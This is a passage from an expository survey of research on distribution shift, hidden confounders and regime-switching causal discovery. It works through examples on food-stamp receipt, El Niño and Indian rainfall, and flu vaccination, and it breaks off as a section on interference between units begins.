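Only P(U) has changed, but P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) have all changed as a result. To someone who sees only X and Y, this looks like the compound shift in the dermatology data. U blocks every path from E, so P(X, Y | U) is invariant, but using this relation requires a record of U. Income does not block the path E → U → Y, so P(Y | X) is unstable even though income is a cause of receiving food stamps.

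The usual corrections for covariate shift and label shift both fail here. Reweighting for covariate shift keeps the old P(Y | X), so it would predict that 45% of households in the second state receive food stamps, but 72% do. The earlier formula for label shift gives 101%, which is impossible and so shows that the label shift assumption is wrong. If the share of households with U = 1 had risen only to 50%, the same formula would have given 65%, which looks plausible, but the true figure would have been 50%.

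A model's accuracy may not reveal the problem either. The best yes-or-no guess in both states is that low-income households receive food stamps and others don't, and it is right 78% of the time in each.

### Causal features in 16 prediction tasks

If the mechanism that produces an outcome is stable, a model that uses all of the outcome's causes should work in any environment. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether predicting from causes helps in practice. They used 16 classification tasks, including the food-stamp task, from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from more than one domain.

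For each task, they sorted the features using published research and their own judgement. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A larger "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, education and former smoking were causal, while obesity and diet were only arguably causal. High blood pressure was anti-causal because diabetes raises the risk of it. In the food-stamp task, 12 of the 28 features were causal, and the larger set contained 25.

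Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, tuned them using only data from the training domains, and measured their accuracy in those domains and in new ones. Models with all the features had the best accuracy in new domains in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal set did at least as well as those with the smaller causal set in every task.

Causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains. The drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Hospital mortality was the only task where causal features gave a smaller drop, and there the models using them predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Methods designed to find invariant relations, including IRM, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the researchers could run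 them.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. In the training domains, models that used only these features were about as accurate as always guessing the more common outcome, and in two of the tasks they were extremely inaccurate in new domains. But adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks.

The researchers also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set only when predicting whether students answer questions correctly, and all of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested. Since that skill is a cause of getting the answer right, this exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

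The comparison with the smaller causal set partly reflects how few features that set contains. It had 5 of the 7,491 features in the two intensive-care tasks, and its models mostly predicted the more common outcome in seven of the 16 tasks. The arguably causal set is a fairer test of whether causal features are more stable. In 15 tasks, its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set, so leaving out the remaining features did not visibly improve stability.

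Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, which assumes that the features include every cause of the outcome and that the outcome's mechanism is the same everywhere. They doubt that such data meet these assumptions. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. They conclude that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real benchmark datasets on which those methods succeed.

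### What the benchmarks test

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that these datasets do not test the theory. They looked at three tasks in which causal features did especially badly: predicting income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features whose relation to the outcome changed most were labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while the relation hardly changed for many features labelled non-causal. They conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders.

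The changes may have another explanation if they were measured one feature at a time. Under the theory, the outcome's relation to all its causes together is stable, but its relation to any single cause can change when another cause becomes more common, even if that other cause is recorded.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation, which showed the same pattern as Coloured MNIST. A model with all the features predicted better than one with only the causal feature when the relations stayed the same, but worse when the non-causal features' relation to the outcome reversed. (In their equation, the "non-causal" features help to produce the outcome, so the simulation really compares stable features with unstable ones.)

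*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) explains why non-causal features can help prediction even when the environment changes. They can act as proxies for unrecorded causes. In the paper's main example, the outcome is H + C + noise, where H is a hidden cause and C is a recorded one. A proxy W equals H − C + noise. H, C and the two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1.

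A model that uses only C has an average squared error of 2, because it misses both H and the noise. W + C equals H plus noise, so a model that uses W and C can partly recover H, which lowers the error to 1.5. The following errors are for models fitted to the original environment:

| Change in the new environment | C only | C and W |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of H rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
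| W gains extra noise with a variance of 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

When the hidden cause H shifts, its non-causal proxy shifts with it, so a model that includes the proxy is more robust than one that leaves it out. Including the proxy does harm only when its link to H weakens.

Zuo and Wang's method uses unlabelled data from the new environment to choose which features to use. For example, extra noise in W raises W's variance, whereas a change in the average of H does not. The method needs training environments in which some proxies fail, so that it can learn which changes in the data indicate a failure. It cannot distinguish a rise of 2 in the average of H from a rise of 2 in W alone, because the recorded features look the same in both cases. Using W improves predictions in the first case but worsens them in the second. In a test on census income data, the gains were small.

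### The evidence for hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders explain why causal features do poorly on these benchmarks. They measured shifts in eight of the datasets using mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the food stamps dataset, they report shifts of 0.108 in P(X), 0.030 in P(Y), 0.126 in P(X | Y) and 2.118 in P(Y | X). They take shifts in all four as a sign of hidden confounding.

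The last figure cannot be right, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information. Seven of the eight datasets have the same problem. By the chain rule for mutual information, the shifts in P(X) and P(Y | X) must add up to the same total as the shifts in P(Y) and P(X | Y). The other three figures therefore put the shift in P(Y | X) at about 0.05.

Even if all four shifts are present, they would not establish that the cause is a hidden confounder, because separate arrows from E to X and Y can produce the same shifts. Reddy and colleagues note that states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, which would change the mechanism for Y.

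They also compared the three sets of features using five training methods with randomly chosen settings. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate method. Its average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. Most of the improvement came from adding more possible causes. For three of the five methods, adding the remaining features slightly lowered accuracy.

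A simulation shows more clearly what a hidden confounder can do. Reddy and colleagues generated data in which Y increased with X within every environment, but environments with a higher average X had a lower average Y, an example of Simpson's paradox. A regression on the pooled data wrongly predicted that Y decreased with X, and IRM behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean, corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

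From this and a theoretical argument, Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relations specific to each environment. Their argument relies on a formula for models that use all the information in their inputs. It equates the information a model's predictions carry about the outcome with the information the inputs carry about it within each environment. This formula does not hold in general. In the food-stamp example, with equal numbers of households from the two states, income carries 0.24 bits of information about receiving food stamps overall but only 0.16 bits within each state. The advice can still be sound. In that example, a low-income household's chance of receiving food stamps is 60% in one state and 86% in the other, so knowing the state helps predict the outcome.

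### Recovering the hidden groups

Suppose that the first state recorded U but the second did not. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive a formula for correcting the predictions. With p for probabilities in the original environment and q for those in the new one, it is:

q(Y | X) ∝ Σ_u p(Y | X, u) p(u | X) q(u) / p(u)

The formula reweights each hidden group by how its share changes between the states. In the first state, half of low-income households have U = 1, so the odds are 1 to 1. Households with U = 1 are 4 times as common in the second state and other households are a quarter as common, so the odds become 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. The corrected chance of receiving food stamps is 0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 30%, or 86%, which is correct.

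We can find q, the new share of U = 1, without labels, as we did for a disease's prevalence. Solving 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 68% gives q = 80%.

If neither state recorded U, the method needs two more variables in the original data: a concept C, through which the inputs X affect the outcome Y, and a proxy W, which depends only on U. In a hospital, X might be a patient's raw records, C a doctor's summary of whether an infection has spread, and W the region where the patient lives, as a proxy for income. The graph has arrows from U to all four recorded variables, plus X → C → Y. The new hospital has to supply only X.

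To recover the hidden groups, we look at patients with the same concept value c and compare two tables. One shows how often each combination of x and w occurs, and the other counts only patients who also have the outcome y:

P(x, w | c) = Σ_u P(u | c) P(x | u, c) P(w | u)

P(x, w, y | c) = Σ_u P(u | c) P(x | u, c) P(w | u) P(y | u, c)

Each hidden group contributes one term to each sum, and a group's terms differ between the sums only by the factor P(y | u, c). If we write the tables as matrices A and B, these factors are the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B, and the eigenvectors give P(W | U). We can then find everything else in the adjustment formula by solving linear equations. This doesn't tell us which group is which, but we don't need to know because the formula sums over the groups.

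The argument has several conditions:

- U has a limited number of groups, and X and W each have at least as many categories as U.
- Every group in the new environment also exists in the original one.
- Groups with the same concept value differ in their chance of the outcome. Otherwise, some eigenvalues would be equal and the method couldn't separate the groups.
- W has no direct link to X, C or Y, and X affects Y only through C.

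Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions usually can't be tested, because nobody observes U. The food-stamp example violates the last condition, since income affects the outcome directly.

A version of the method for continuous data was tested in a simulation designed to make ordinary training fail. The share of one hidden group rose from 10% to 90%, and the proxy was noisy.

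| Method | AUC in the new environment |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 |
| Covariate shift correction | 0.33 |
| Label shift correction | 0.68 |
| Concept and proxy | 0.81 |
| Adjustment formula with U recorded | 0.92 |
| Training on labelled data from the new environment | 0.92 |

Correcting for covariate shift produced a ranking worse than guessing. A neural network that respected the graph used the concept and proxy to close about half of the gap between no correction and the ideal. A similar network without the graph's structure did no better than an uncorrected model, and the eigenvalue method did worse than an uncorrected model when the proxy was this noisy.

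### Predicting without recovering the hidden groups

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, show how to correct the predictions without working out anything about the hidden groups. They look for a "bridge function" that links the proxy directly to the outcome. This requires both the proxy and the inputs from the new environment, plus either a concept variable or labelled data from several environments.

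In the food-stamp example, suppose a survey asks households whether jobs are hard to find, and let W = 1 if a household says yes. Where jobs are scarce, 90% of households say yes, compared with 10% elsewhere. We have labelled data from two states and want to make predictions for a third.

| Low-income households | First state | Second state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live where jobs are scarce (unrecorded) | 50% | 80% | 94% |
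| Say jobs are hard to find | 50% | 74% | 85% |
| Receive food stamps | 60% | 78% | ? |

(Here, U = 1 for 20%, 50% and 80% of all households in the three states.)

Between the first two states, the share saying "yes" rises by 24 percentage points and the share receiving food stamps rises by 18. Both shares are linear functions of U, so they are also linearly related to each other, with a slope of 18/24 = 0.75. The predicted share receiving food stamps in the new state is therefore 60% + 0.75 × (85.3% − 50%) = 86%, which is correct. This calculation doesn't require estimating U or knowing how accurate the survey was.

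The bridge function is this line written as a score for each answer. For low-income households, "no" scores 0.225 and "yes" scores 0.975, and the average score in any state equals the share who receive food stamps. In general, the bridge function m satisfies

E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) P_r(w | x)

in every environment r. With two hidden groups there are two unknown scores for each x, so we need two environments. Tsai and colleagues prove that if U has k categories, then k environments and a proxy with k categories are enough, provided that the environments and the proxy's answers differ sufficiently.

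With a concept variable, a single labelled environment can be enough. Among people with the same concept value, the proportions of the hidden groups vary with the input, and this variation replaces the variation between states.

Completeness is the condition that the data reflect every relevant difference in U. It can fail when U is continuous, because no finite number of environments can reveal every way a continuous variable might affect the outcome. Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink as the number of environments grows, if the relation is smooth. In simulations, their method worked well for a continuous U with only two training environments.

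Their results on real images were mixed. They resampled chest X-rays so that the relation between a patient's sex and having a normal X-ray differed between environments. The proxy was age, and the concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report. With the concept, the method recovered much of the performance of a model trained in the new environment. With two labelled environments and no concept, it did no better than similar models that did not use data from the new environment. The two environments were very similar, with values of 10% and 20% for the quantity that varied. In the food-stamp example, this is like drawing a line through two points that are close together, so that a small error in either greatly changes the prediction for a distant state.

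All these methods assume that the environment does not affect the proxy directly. Suppose the new state words its survey differently, so that 30% of households instead of 10% say "yes" where jobs are not scarce. The bridge function would then predict that 48% of households without a low income receive food stamps, when 40% actually do.

We can use the same bridge function to answer causal questions. If every household in the new state had a low income, 78% would receive food stamps, compared with 86% of the households that have a low income now. To calculate the 78%, we average the low-income scores over the survey answers of all households instead of only the low-income ones. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) studies this causal version of the problem.

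### Proxies that miss some differences

A proxy may not distinguish some of the hidden groups. For example, if jobs can be plentiful, seasonal or scarce, but households give the same survey answers whether jobs are seasonal or scarce, then completeness fails. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, merge such groups into one class and prove that the right prediction can still be unique if the environments mix the classes in sufficiently different proportions.

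Their proof also assumes that differences within a class don't affect the outcome. If, within one class, households with seasonal jobs were less likely to receive food stamps than households where jobs are scarce, two states could have identical survey answers but different rates of food-stamp receipt. Rahiminasab and colleagues say that nobody can test this assumption directly, but they suggest an indirect check. If better proxies or more varied environments add information about the classes without improving the predictions, the proxy may be missing something important.

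Even without a recorded proxy, a batch of inputs can provide information about the environment. In the original food-stamp example, one household's income says little about which state it lives in, but a state where 68% of households have a low income is clearly different from one where 32% do. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, study models that receive such a batch along with the input they have to classify. They prove that the batch can improve predictions only if two conditions hold:

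- The batch reveals something about the environment that the single input does not. This fails for Zech and colleagues' X-rays, where one image was almost always enough to identify the hospital.
- The environment reveals something about the outcome that the input does not. This fails under covariate shift.

A batch unlike any in the training data also suggests that the environment is new. When Müller and colleagues detect such a batch, they switch from the model that predicts best in familiar environments to a more robust one. The approach assumes that the whole batch comes from one environment, which is harder to guarantee when a hidden state changes over time, as in climate data.

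### Leaving out what the confounder affects

Another response is to ignore the part of the inputs that the hidden confounder affects. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang, 2026) analyses this for linear models. It shows that when the confounder's variation changes, the best linear model can change too, and that reweighting the inputs does not fix this. The paper's method compares labelled data from the old environment with unlabelled data from the new one to look for combinations of inputs that vary in the same way in both environments and predict the outcome.

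Such a model is stable but not always more accurate. Suppose an input equals the confounder plus noise with a variance of 1 and has no effect of its own on the outcome, while a one-unit rise in the confounder raises the outcome by 1. If the confounder has a variance of 4 in the old environment, the best coefficient for the input is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Leaving the input out sets its coefficient to 0, which is better than 0.8 only if the best coefficient in the new environment is below 0.4. This requires the confounder's variance to fall below about 0.67. If the variance rises, the input predicts the confounder better, and leaving it out makes the predictions worse.

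### When invariance survives hidden causes

Invariance can hold even when a cause is hidden. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hidden mediators from hidden confounders. In its theory, the environment may change the recorded inputs but not the hidden variables or the outcome's mechanism.

A hidden mediator lies on the path from an input to the outcome. For example, a household with a low income may use up its savings and so apply for food stamps. If the environment affects only income, the graph is E → income → savings → food stamps. Conditioning on income blocks the path from E to food stamps, so P(food stamps | income) is invariant even if nobody records savings.

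A hidden confounder is more of a problem, even if its distribution never changes. Suppose the share of households where jobs are scarce stays at 20%, but a wage subsidy makes low incomes equally common in every area. Low-income households are then no more likely than others to live where jobs are scarce, and their chance of receiving food stamps falls from 60% to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 42%. The chance changes because income is a collider on the path E → income ← U → food stamps, so conditioning on income opens that path.

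A property called weak invariance still holds. The equation that produces the outcome and the distribution of its error term stay the same, but the error term now includes the confounder and is therefore related to the inputs, so an ordinary regression cannot recover the equation. Borriero and colleagues use instruments, which are recorded variables that affect an input but have no other connection to the outcome. In a simulation with hidden confounders, their test identified the right set of causes in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% for a version that ignored the confounders.

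Weak invariance is more useful for finding causes than for making predictions. It implies that raising a household's income would have the same effect in every environment, but P(Y | X) can still change between environments. Weak invariance fails under the graph E → U, because the distribution of the error term changes too.

Borriero and colleagues also applied their tests to measurements of 11 molecules in human cells under two experimental conditions. They looked for the causes of two of the molecules and found three others that together passed the ordinary test. When they hid one of the three, the remaining pair failed that test but passed the weaker one, with four other molecules as instruments. This fits the theory, although passing means only that they found no evidence of a change. Their choice of instruments also relied on causal links that biologists had already established.

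## El Niño and Indian rainfall: hidden regimes in time

Most of the methods so far need a label showing which environment each data point came from, but a long time series often has no such label. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to reduce rainfall in India during the summer monsoon but has little effect on it in winter. To someone who knew nothing about the monsoon, the effect would seem to come and go for no reason. Researchers use the term "regime" for a period in which the causal relations stay the same.

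In *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series*, Saggioro, de Wiljes and colleagues (2020) present Regime-PCMCI, an algorithm that looks for the regimes and the causal graph of each regime together.

### Alternating between regimes and graphs

The algorithm builds on PCMCI, which infers causal arrows from time series. PCMCI tests whether an earlier value of one variable is still related to a later value of another after accounting for the likely causes of both. It assumes that the relations never change, so Regime-PCMCI applies it to one regime at a time:

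1. Assign the time steps to regimes at random.
2. Run PCMCI on each regime's time steps, and fit a linear equation that predicts each variable from its inferred causes.
3. Predict every time step with each regime's equations, then reassign the time steps to the regimes that predict them best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Step 3 solves this problem:

minimise Σ_t Σ_k γ_k(t) ‖x_t − x̂_k(t)‖²

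Here x_t is the set of measurements at time t, x̂_k(t) is regime k's prediction of them, and γ_k(t) is the weight given to regime k at that time. The weights at each time add up to 1. A limit on the number of switches prevents the algorithm from fitting every unusual month with a change of regime. Because the procedure can converge to a poor solution, the researchers run it from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest error.

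The user has to supply the number of regimes and the limit on switches. The method also assumes that regimes last for many time steps, that every effect takes at least one time step, and that the variables have no hidden common causes within a regime.

Saggioro and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated data with two variables and two regimes, giving it the right number of regimes and switches. When the effect of X on Y alternated between 0.8 and −0.8, ordinary PCMCI found no link because the two effects cancelled, but Regime-PCMCI recovered both.

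| Difference between the regimes | Time steps assigned correctly |
|---|---|
| X's effect on Y changes from 0.8 to −0.8 | 97% |
| Y affects X instead of X affecting Y | 97% |
| X takes two time steps to affect Y instead of one | 94% |
| X's effect on its own next value falls from 0.8 to 0.1 | 57% |

When an effect weakened without changing sign, the algorithm did little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. In that case, equations fitted to a mixture of the two regimes predicted the data nearly as well as the correct equations, so a small prediction error doesn't guarantee that the regimes are correct.

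The researchers used monthly records of El Niño and Indian rainfall from 1871 to 2016. They set the algorithm to find two regimes and allowed 292 switches between them, or two a year, but did not tell it which months belonged to each regime. In the 13 best of 100 random starts, El Niño affected rainfall in only one regime, where a rise of one standard deviation in the El Niño index lowered rainfall by 0.4 standard deviations. This regime contained 70% of the months from June to September, while the other contained 60% of those from December to March.

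The result agrees with what climate scientists already believed, but the regimes do not closely match the seasons, since the method put 40% of winter months in the "summer" regime. The number of switches between regimes was also set using knowledge of the seasons. El Niño is thought to affect Indian rainfall within several weeks, so part of the effect may occur within a single month, where this version of the method cannot detect it.

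### Years that all look alike

An analyst who knew about the monsoon could have used the season as the environment. The year would have been a poor choice because every year contains both a summer and a winter.

For example, suppose X and Y are each either +1 or −1, and Y equals X in one regime and −X in the other. X is equally likely to have either value, and every calendar year contains six months of each regime. Then in every year, Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the value of X. A test for an arrow from the year to Y would therefore not detect one, although the mechanism reverses at least once a year. X also meets the condition for invariant risk minimisation, because the same classifier, random guessing, is the best possible in every year.

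P(Y | X) is the same in all these years, but it could change. If the first regime lasts nine months next year, Y will equal X 75% of the time instead of 50%.

Labels that are slightly too coarse make a shift look smaller than it is. If the first regime takes up 60% of one year and 40% of the next, the share of cases in which Y equals X differs by 20 percentage points between the years, but by 100 points between the regimes. Labels of the right length have the same effect if their dates are wrong. If each six-month label starts a month late, Y equals X in 83% of the cases labelled as the first regime and 17% of those labelled as the second.

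*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for methods that look for stable inputs. If a misleading input's relation to the outcome does not vary enough between the training environments, these methods cannot tell it apart from the stable inputs, however much data they have.

Satellite data on African vegetation suggest that pooling seasons can weaken a real relationship. Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, fitted a model with hidden regimes to 16-day measurements of greenness. Without using the calendar, the model found three regimes that recurred every year, roughly March to May, June to August, and September to February. The strongest correlation between El Niño and later greenness was 0.38 over the whole series, but 0.49 in the spring regime and 0.53 in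 the autumn and winter one. However, each figure is the highest of about 160 correlations, across ten components of the vegetation data and a range of delays, and such a maximum tends to be larger in a smaller sample.

### Systems with memory

Even an accurate label for the current regime may not be enough. Suppose soil keeps half of its moisture from one month to the next and gains 10 units a month in a wet regime but 2 in a dry one. Moisture settles at 20 units in a long wet regime and 4 in a long dry one. But when a long wet regime ends, the first dry month has 12 units, the second 8 and the third 6. The distribution of moisture in dry months therefore depends on how recently the regime changed.

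In the graph, last month's regime affects last month's moisture, which affects this month's moisture. This path stays open if we condition only on the current regime, but we can block it by also conditioning on last month's moisture, which is easy if someone has measured it.

The regime in one month can depend on the regime in the month before. In the example with X and Y, suppose each regime has a 90% chance of lasting into the next month. We could then check whether Y equalled X last month, assume the same holds this month, and be right 90% of the time. A model that treats the months of each year as unrelated would be right only half the time. A single environment node cannot represent this dependence, so the graph needs a separate node for each month's regime, with an arrow from each one to the next.

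A Markov switching model has this structure. In its simplest form, the measurements x_t depend on the previous measurements and the current regime r_t:

p(x_0, …, x_T) = Σ p(r_0, …, r_T) p(x_0 | r_0) Π_t p(x_t | x_{t−1}, r_t)

The sum is over every possible sequence of regimes, and the product runs from t = 1 to T.

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the data determine both the number of regimes and the mechanism in each, apart from the regimes' names. Their main condition is that the noise within each regime is normally distributed. For example, if X could take any value instead of just +1 or −1, a plot of Y against X would show two crossing lines, one for each regime. Without the assumption about noise, a single unchanging mechanism with two-peaked noise would explain the plot equally well.

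*Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane, 2026) extends the proof to other noise distributions and to effects that occur within one time step. Such effects are common when measurements are infrequent. For example, insulin acts on blood sugar in less than the five minutes between glucose monitor readings.

They also criticise two later algorithms that, like Regime-PCMCI, alternate between assigning regimes and inferring graphs. The step that infers the graph assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes, but the regime is one while the regime assignments are still wrong. For instance, if temperature and humidity are both higher in summer, they will be correlated in a group of months that mixes the seasons, even if neither affects the other.

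Hulsman and colleagues' method, FlowMSM, finds the regimes first and then infers the graphs. In simulations with ten variables, three regimes and nonlinear effects, it assigned 97% of time steps correctly, compared with 50% for Regime-PCMCI. The test conditions favoured FlowMSM, because the data consisted of 100 short series that Regime-PCMCI had to analyse separately, and the regimes lasted only ten time steps on average, whereas Regime-PCMCI is designed for persistent regimes.

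### Time as a stand-in for the environment

An analyst can use time itself as the environment node instead of recovering the regimes. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds to the graph a node C, whose value is the time or the dataset number. Its method, CD-NOD, starts by linking every pair of nodes. It removes the link between a variable and C if the two are independent given some set of other variables. It then removes the link between two variables if they are independent given some set that may include C. Any variable still linked to C has a changing mechanism.

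These changes help show which way the arrows point. In one of the paper's examples, V₂ equals 0.3V₁ plus noise in one dataset and 0.7V₁ plus noise in another, while the distribution of V₁ is the same in both. Since V₁ is independent of C but V₂ is not, V₁ must be the cause. If the mechanisms of both variables change, the method checks whether P(cause) and P(effect | cause) vary independently, which generally happens only in the true direction.

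Huang and colleagues allow hidden common causes that are functions of the dataset number or smooth functions of time. A government's economic policy, which affects many share prices at once, might be one such cause. Conditioning on C then fixes the hidden cause and removes the false links it creates. In the food-stamp example, job scarcity varied between households in the same state, so conditioning on the state would not be enough.

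The smoothness condition also limits which regimes the method can handle. The date of a measurement is a good guide to its regime if regimes last for hundreds of measurements, but a poor one if the regime flips at random every few measurements. In the example with X and Y, using the year as C would again reveal nothing, while exact dates might reveal the switches. CD-NOD would then show that the mechanism for Y changes over time, but it would produce one graph for the whole period rather than one for each regime. We also could not use it to predict next month's regime unless the changes followed a pattern, as seasons do.

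### Inferring environments without extra information

If nobody recorded the environments or the order of the data, it may seem possible to recover them by looking for groups of data points that behave differently. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that this cannot work in general. Their example adapts Coloured MNIST, the dataset of coloured digits, and considers two ways in which the same images and labels could arise:

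| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape causes the label, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape causes the label, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour causes the label, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour causes the label, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, environments pooled equally | 75% | 85% |

The two processes produce identical pooled data. For example, both features match the label in 63.75% of images under either process. No algorithm can therefore tell from the pooled data which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any such mixture of environments.

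They then tested this on images, with the misleading feature mostly reversed in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the environment labels, was right 66.4% of the time when shape caused the label and 84.7% when colour did. EIIL, which infers environments using an ordinary trained model, was right 67.2% of the time in the first case and 17.8% in the second. It succeeded in the first case because its built-in preference happened to suit the data.

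Lin and colleagues' remedy is to record something else about each data point, such as its time or location. Their method, ZIN, uses this extra variable to split the data into environments in which the misleading inputs' relation to the outcome varies as much as possible. They prove that two conditions are needed:

- Once the stable inputs are known, the extra variable says nothing more about the outcome.
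- For every misleading input, some split based on the extra variable changes its relation to the outcome.

In one test, models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 had to predict the prices of houses built later. With the year of construction as the extra variable, ZIN had an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training. In another test, models trained on satellite data from other continents had to classify land cover in Africa. ZIN was right 66.1% of the time when it used location and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result for climate to a violation of the first condition, since climate helps to predict land cover directly.

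El Niño violates the first condition too if the month is the extra variable. Rainfall responds to El Niño differently in different months, so knowing the month still helps predict rainfall once El Niño is known. A forecaster should therefore include the month in the model instead of using it to find inputs that are stable all year.

Knowing the order of the data is not enough by itself either. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers an agent that acts in a world with m hidden environments and knows neither how the environments behave nor how they switch. For any method of guessing the current environment, there is a world in which the guess is right with probability only 1/m. The proofs for Markov switching models still hold because they exclude such worlds by restricting the mechanisms.

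### Links that switch separately

A regime differs from noise because it persists. If a coin toss decided each month whether Y equalled X or −X, no data could distinguish a switching mechanism from an unchanging one with a random input. Rabel and Runge (2025), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, make the general point that data alone cannot always show whether a single unchanging process produced them. The analyst has to decide what kind of pattern to look for, such as contexts that persist over time or cover neighbouring places.

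Rabel and Runge also object to the usual strategy of recovering whole regimes and then inferring a graph for each. If ten links in a climate system switch on and off separately, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and few of them will have enough data to infer a graph. Treating each link on its own reduces this to ten problems with two states each.

Their other objection is that the usual strategy can perform worse with more data. Suppose an algorithm wrongly assigns 5% of summer months to winter. The "winter" data then contain a weak link between El Niño and rainfall that comes from the summer months. A test on a short record will probably miss this link, but a test on a long enough record will detect it and add a false arrow to the winter graph. Longer records also tend to contain more switches to locate, so the regime assignments may not improve fast enough to prevent this error.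 In Rabel and Runge's simulations, methods that recover regimes first did substantially worse on large datasets.

Their alternative changes the independence test. It classifies each pair of variables as always independent, always dependent, or independent in some contexts and dependent in others, without having to assign time steps to contexts. Existing algorithms can use its results to build the graphs. So far, they have mainly tested this approach on linear relations without hidden common causes.

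### Changes in mechanisms that nobody observes

Sometimes the environments are known but the variables whose mechanisms change are hidden. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a 50-question personality test taken in several countries. The answers reflect five hidden traits that affect one another, and the aim is to find which traits' mechanisms differ between countries.

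In their model, the answers are X = GZ, where Z contains the traits and G is an unknown table of weights. Each trait is a linear function of its causes plus noise. Independent component analysis, a standard technique, recovers the noise terms in each country, but their order and signs are arbitrary. The researchers match the terms between countries by the shapes of their distributions and compare the formulas that calculate each term from the answers. If a formula is the same in both countries, apart from its sign, the mechanism for that trait has not changed.

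The method doesn't require knowing how the traits affect one another, and the arrows between them may even reverse between countries. However, G must be the same everywhere, so people with the same traits must answer the questions in the same way in every country. Each noise term's distribution may differ between countries only in scale, no two terms may have distributions of the same shape, and at most one may be normally distributed. For weather data, the method could compare hidden mechanisms in summer and winter, but someone would have to separate the seasons first.

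### Regimes that the system itself causes

The weather can't change the season, which the calendar determines, but rain can turn dry soil wet. Günther and colleagues' algorithm, mentioned earlier, handles regimes like soil wetness that the weather can change. When an independence test conditions on the context variable, the algorithm uses data from a single context. Otherwise, it uses data pooled across contexts.

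This rule works because the two errors occur in different parts of the graph. Splitting the data creates false links between causes of the context, such as rain and evaporation, so the algorithm has to test these pairs on pooled data. Links that exist in only one context involve variables that the context affects. If heat damages crops only in dry soil, for example, soil moisture has an arrow into crop damage, and the algorithm can find the link between heat and damage by testing dry periods separately. If there are no feedback loops through the context variable, no pair of variables needs to be tested both ways.

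The algorithm requires a record of the context and no hidden common causes. The recorded context must also be what changes the links, not merely something that varies with the real cause. In simulations, the algorithm found fewer false links than separate analyses of each context. But without information about which variables the context affected, it had difficulty outperforming methods that pool all the data, probably because its independence test was unsuited to a mix of categorical and continuous variables.

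A hidden regime is even harder to handle when the measured variables affect it. Hulsman and colleagues assume in their proof that they do not. They cite an earlier result that allows such influence when the noise is normally distributed, and say that extending it to other kinds of noise would be difficult.

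## Social networks and retrained models: environments that influence one another

A selection diagram describes one typical unit, such as a patient or a household, and treats all the others as independent copies of it. It can have an arrow from a person's vaccination to whether that person catches flu, but not to whether someone else does. Statisticians call such effects between units interference, and passive smoking is another example.

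Suppose a flu vaccine halves the risk of anyone who receives it, and everyone's risk also halves once half the town is vaccinated, because fewer people pass on the virus. In a town where almost nobody is vaccinated, the risk is 20% without the vaccine and 10% with it. In a half-vaccinated town, the risks are 10% and 5%. The benefit falls from 10 percentage points to 5, although the vaccine acts on the body in the same way in both towns. If people mix evenly, we can represent this by adding the path E → share vaccinated → flu to the graph. But in a social network, each person has different contacts, so one figure for the whole town is not enough.

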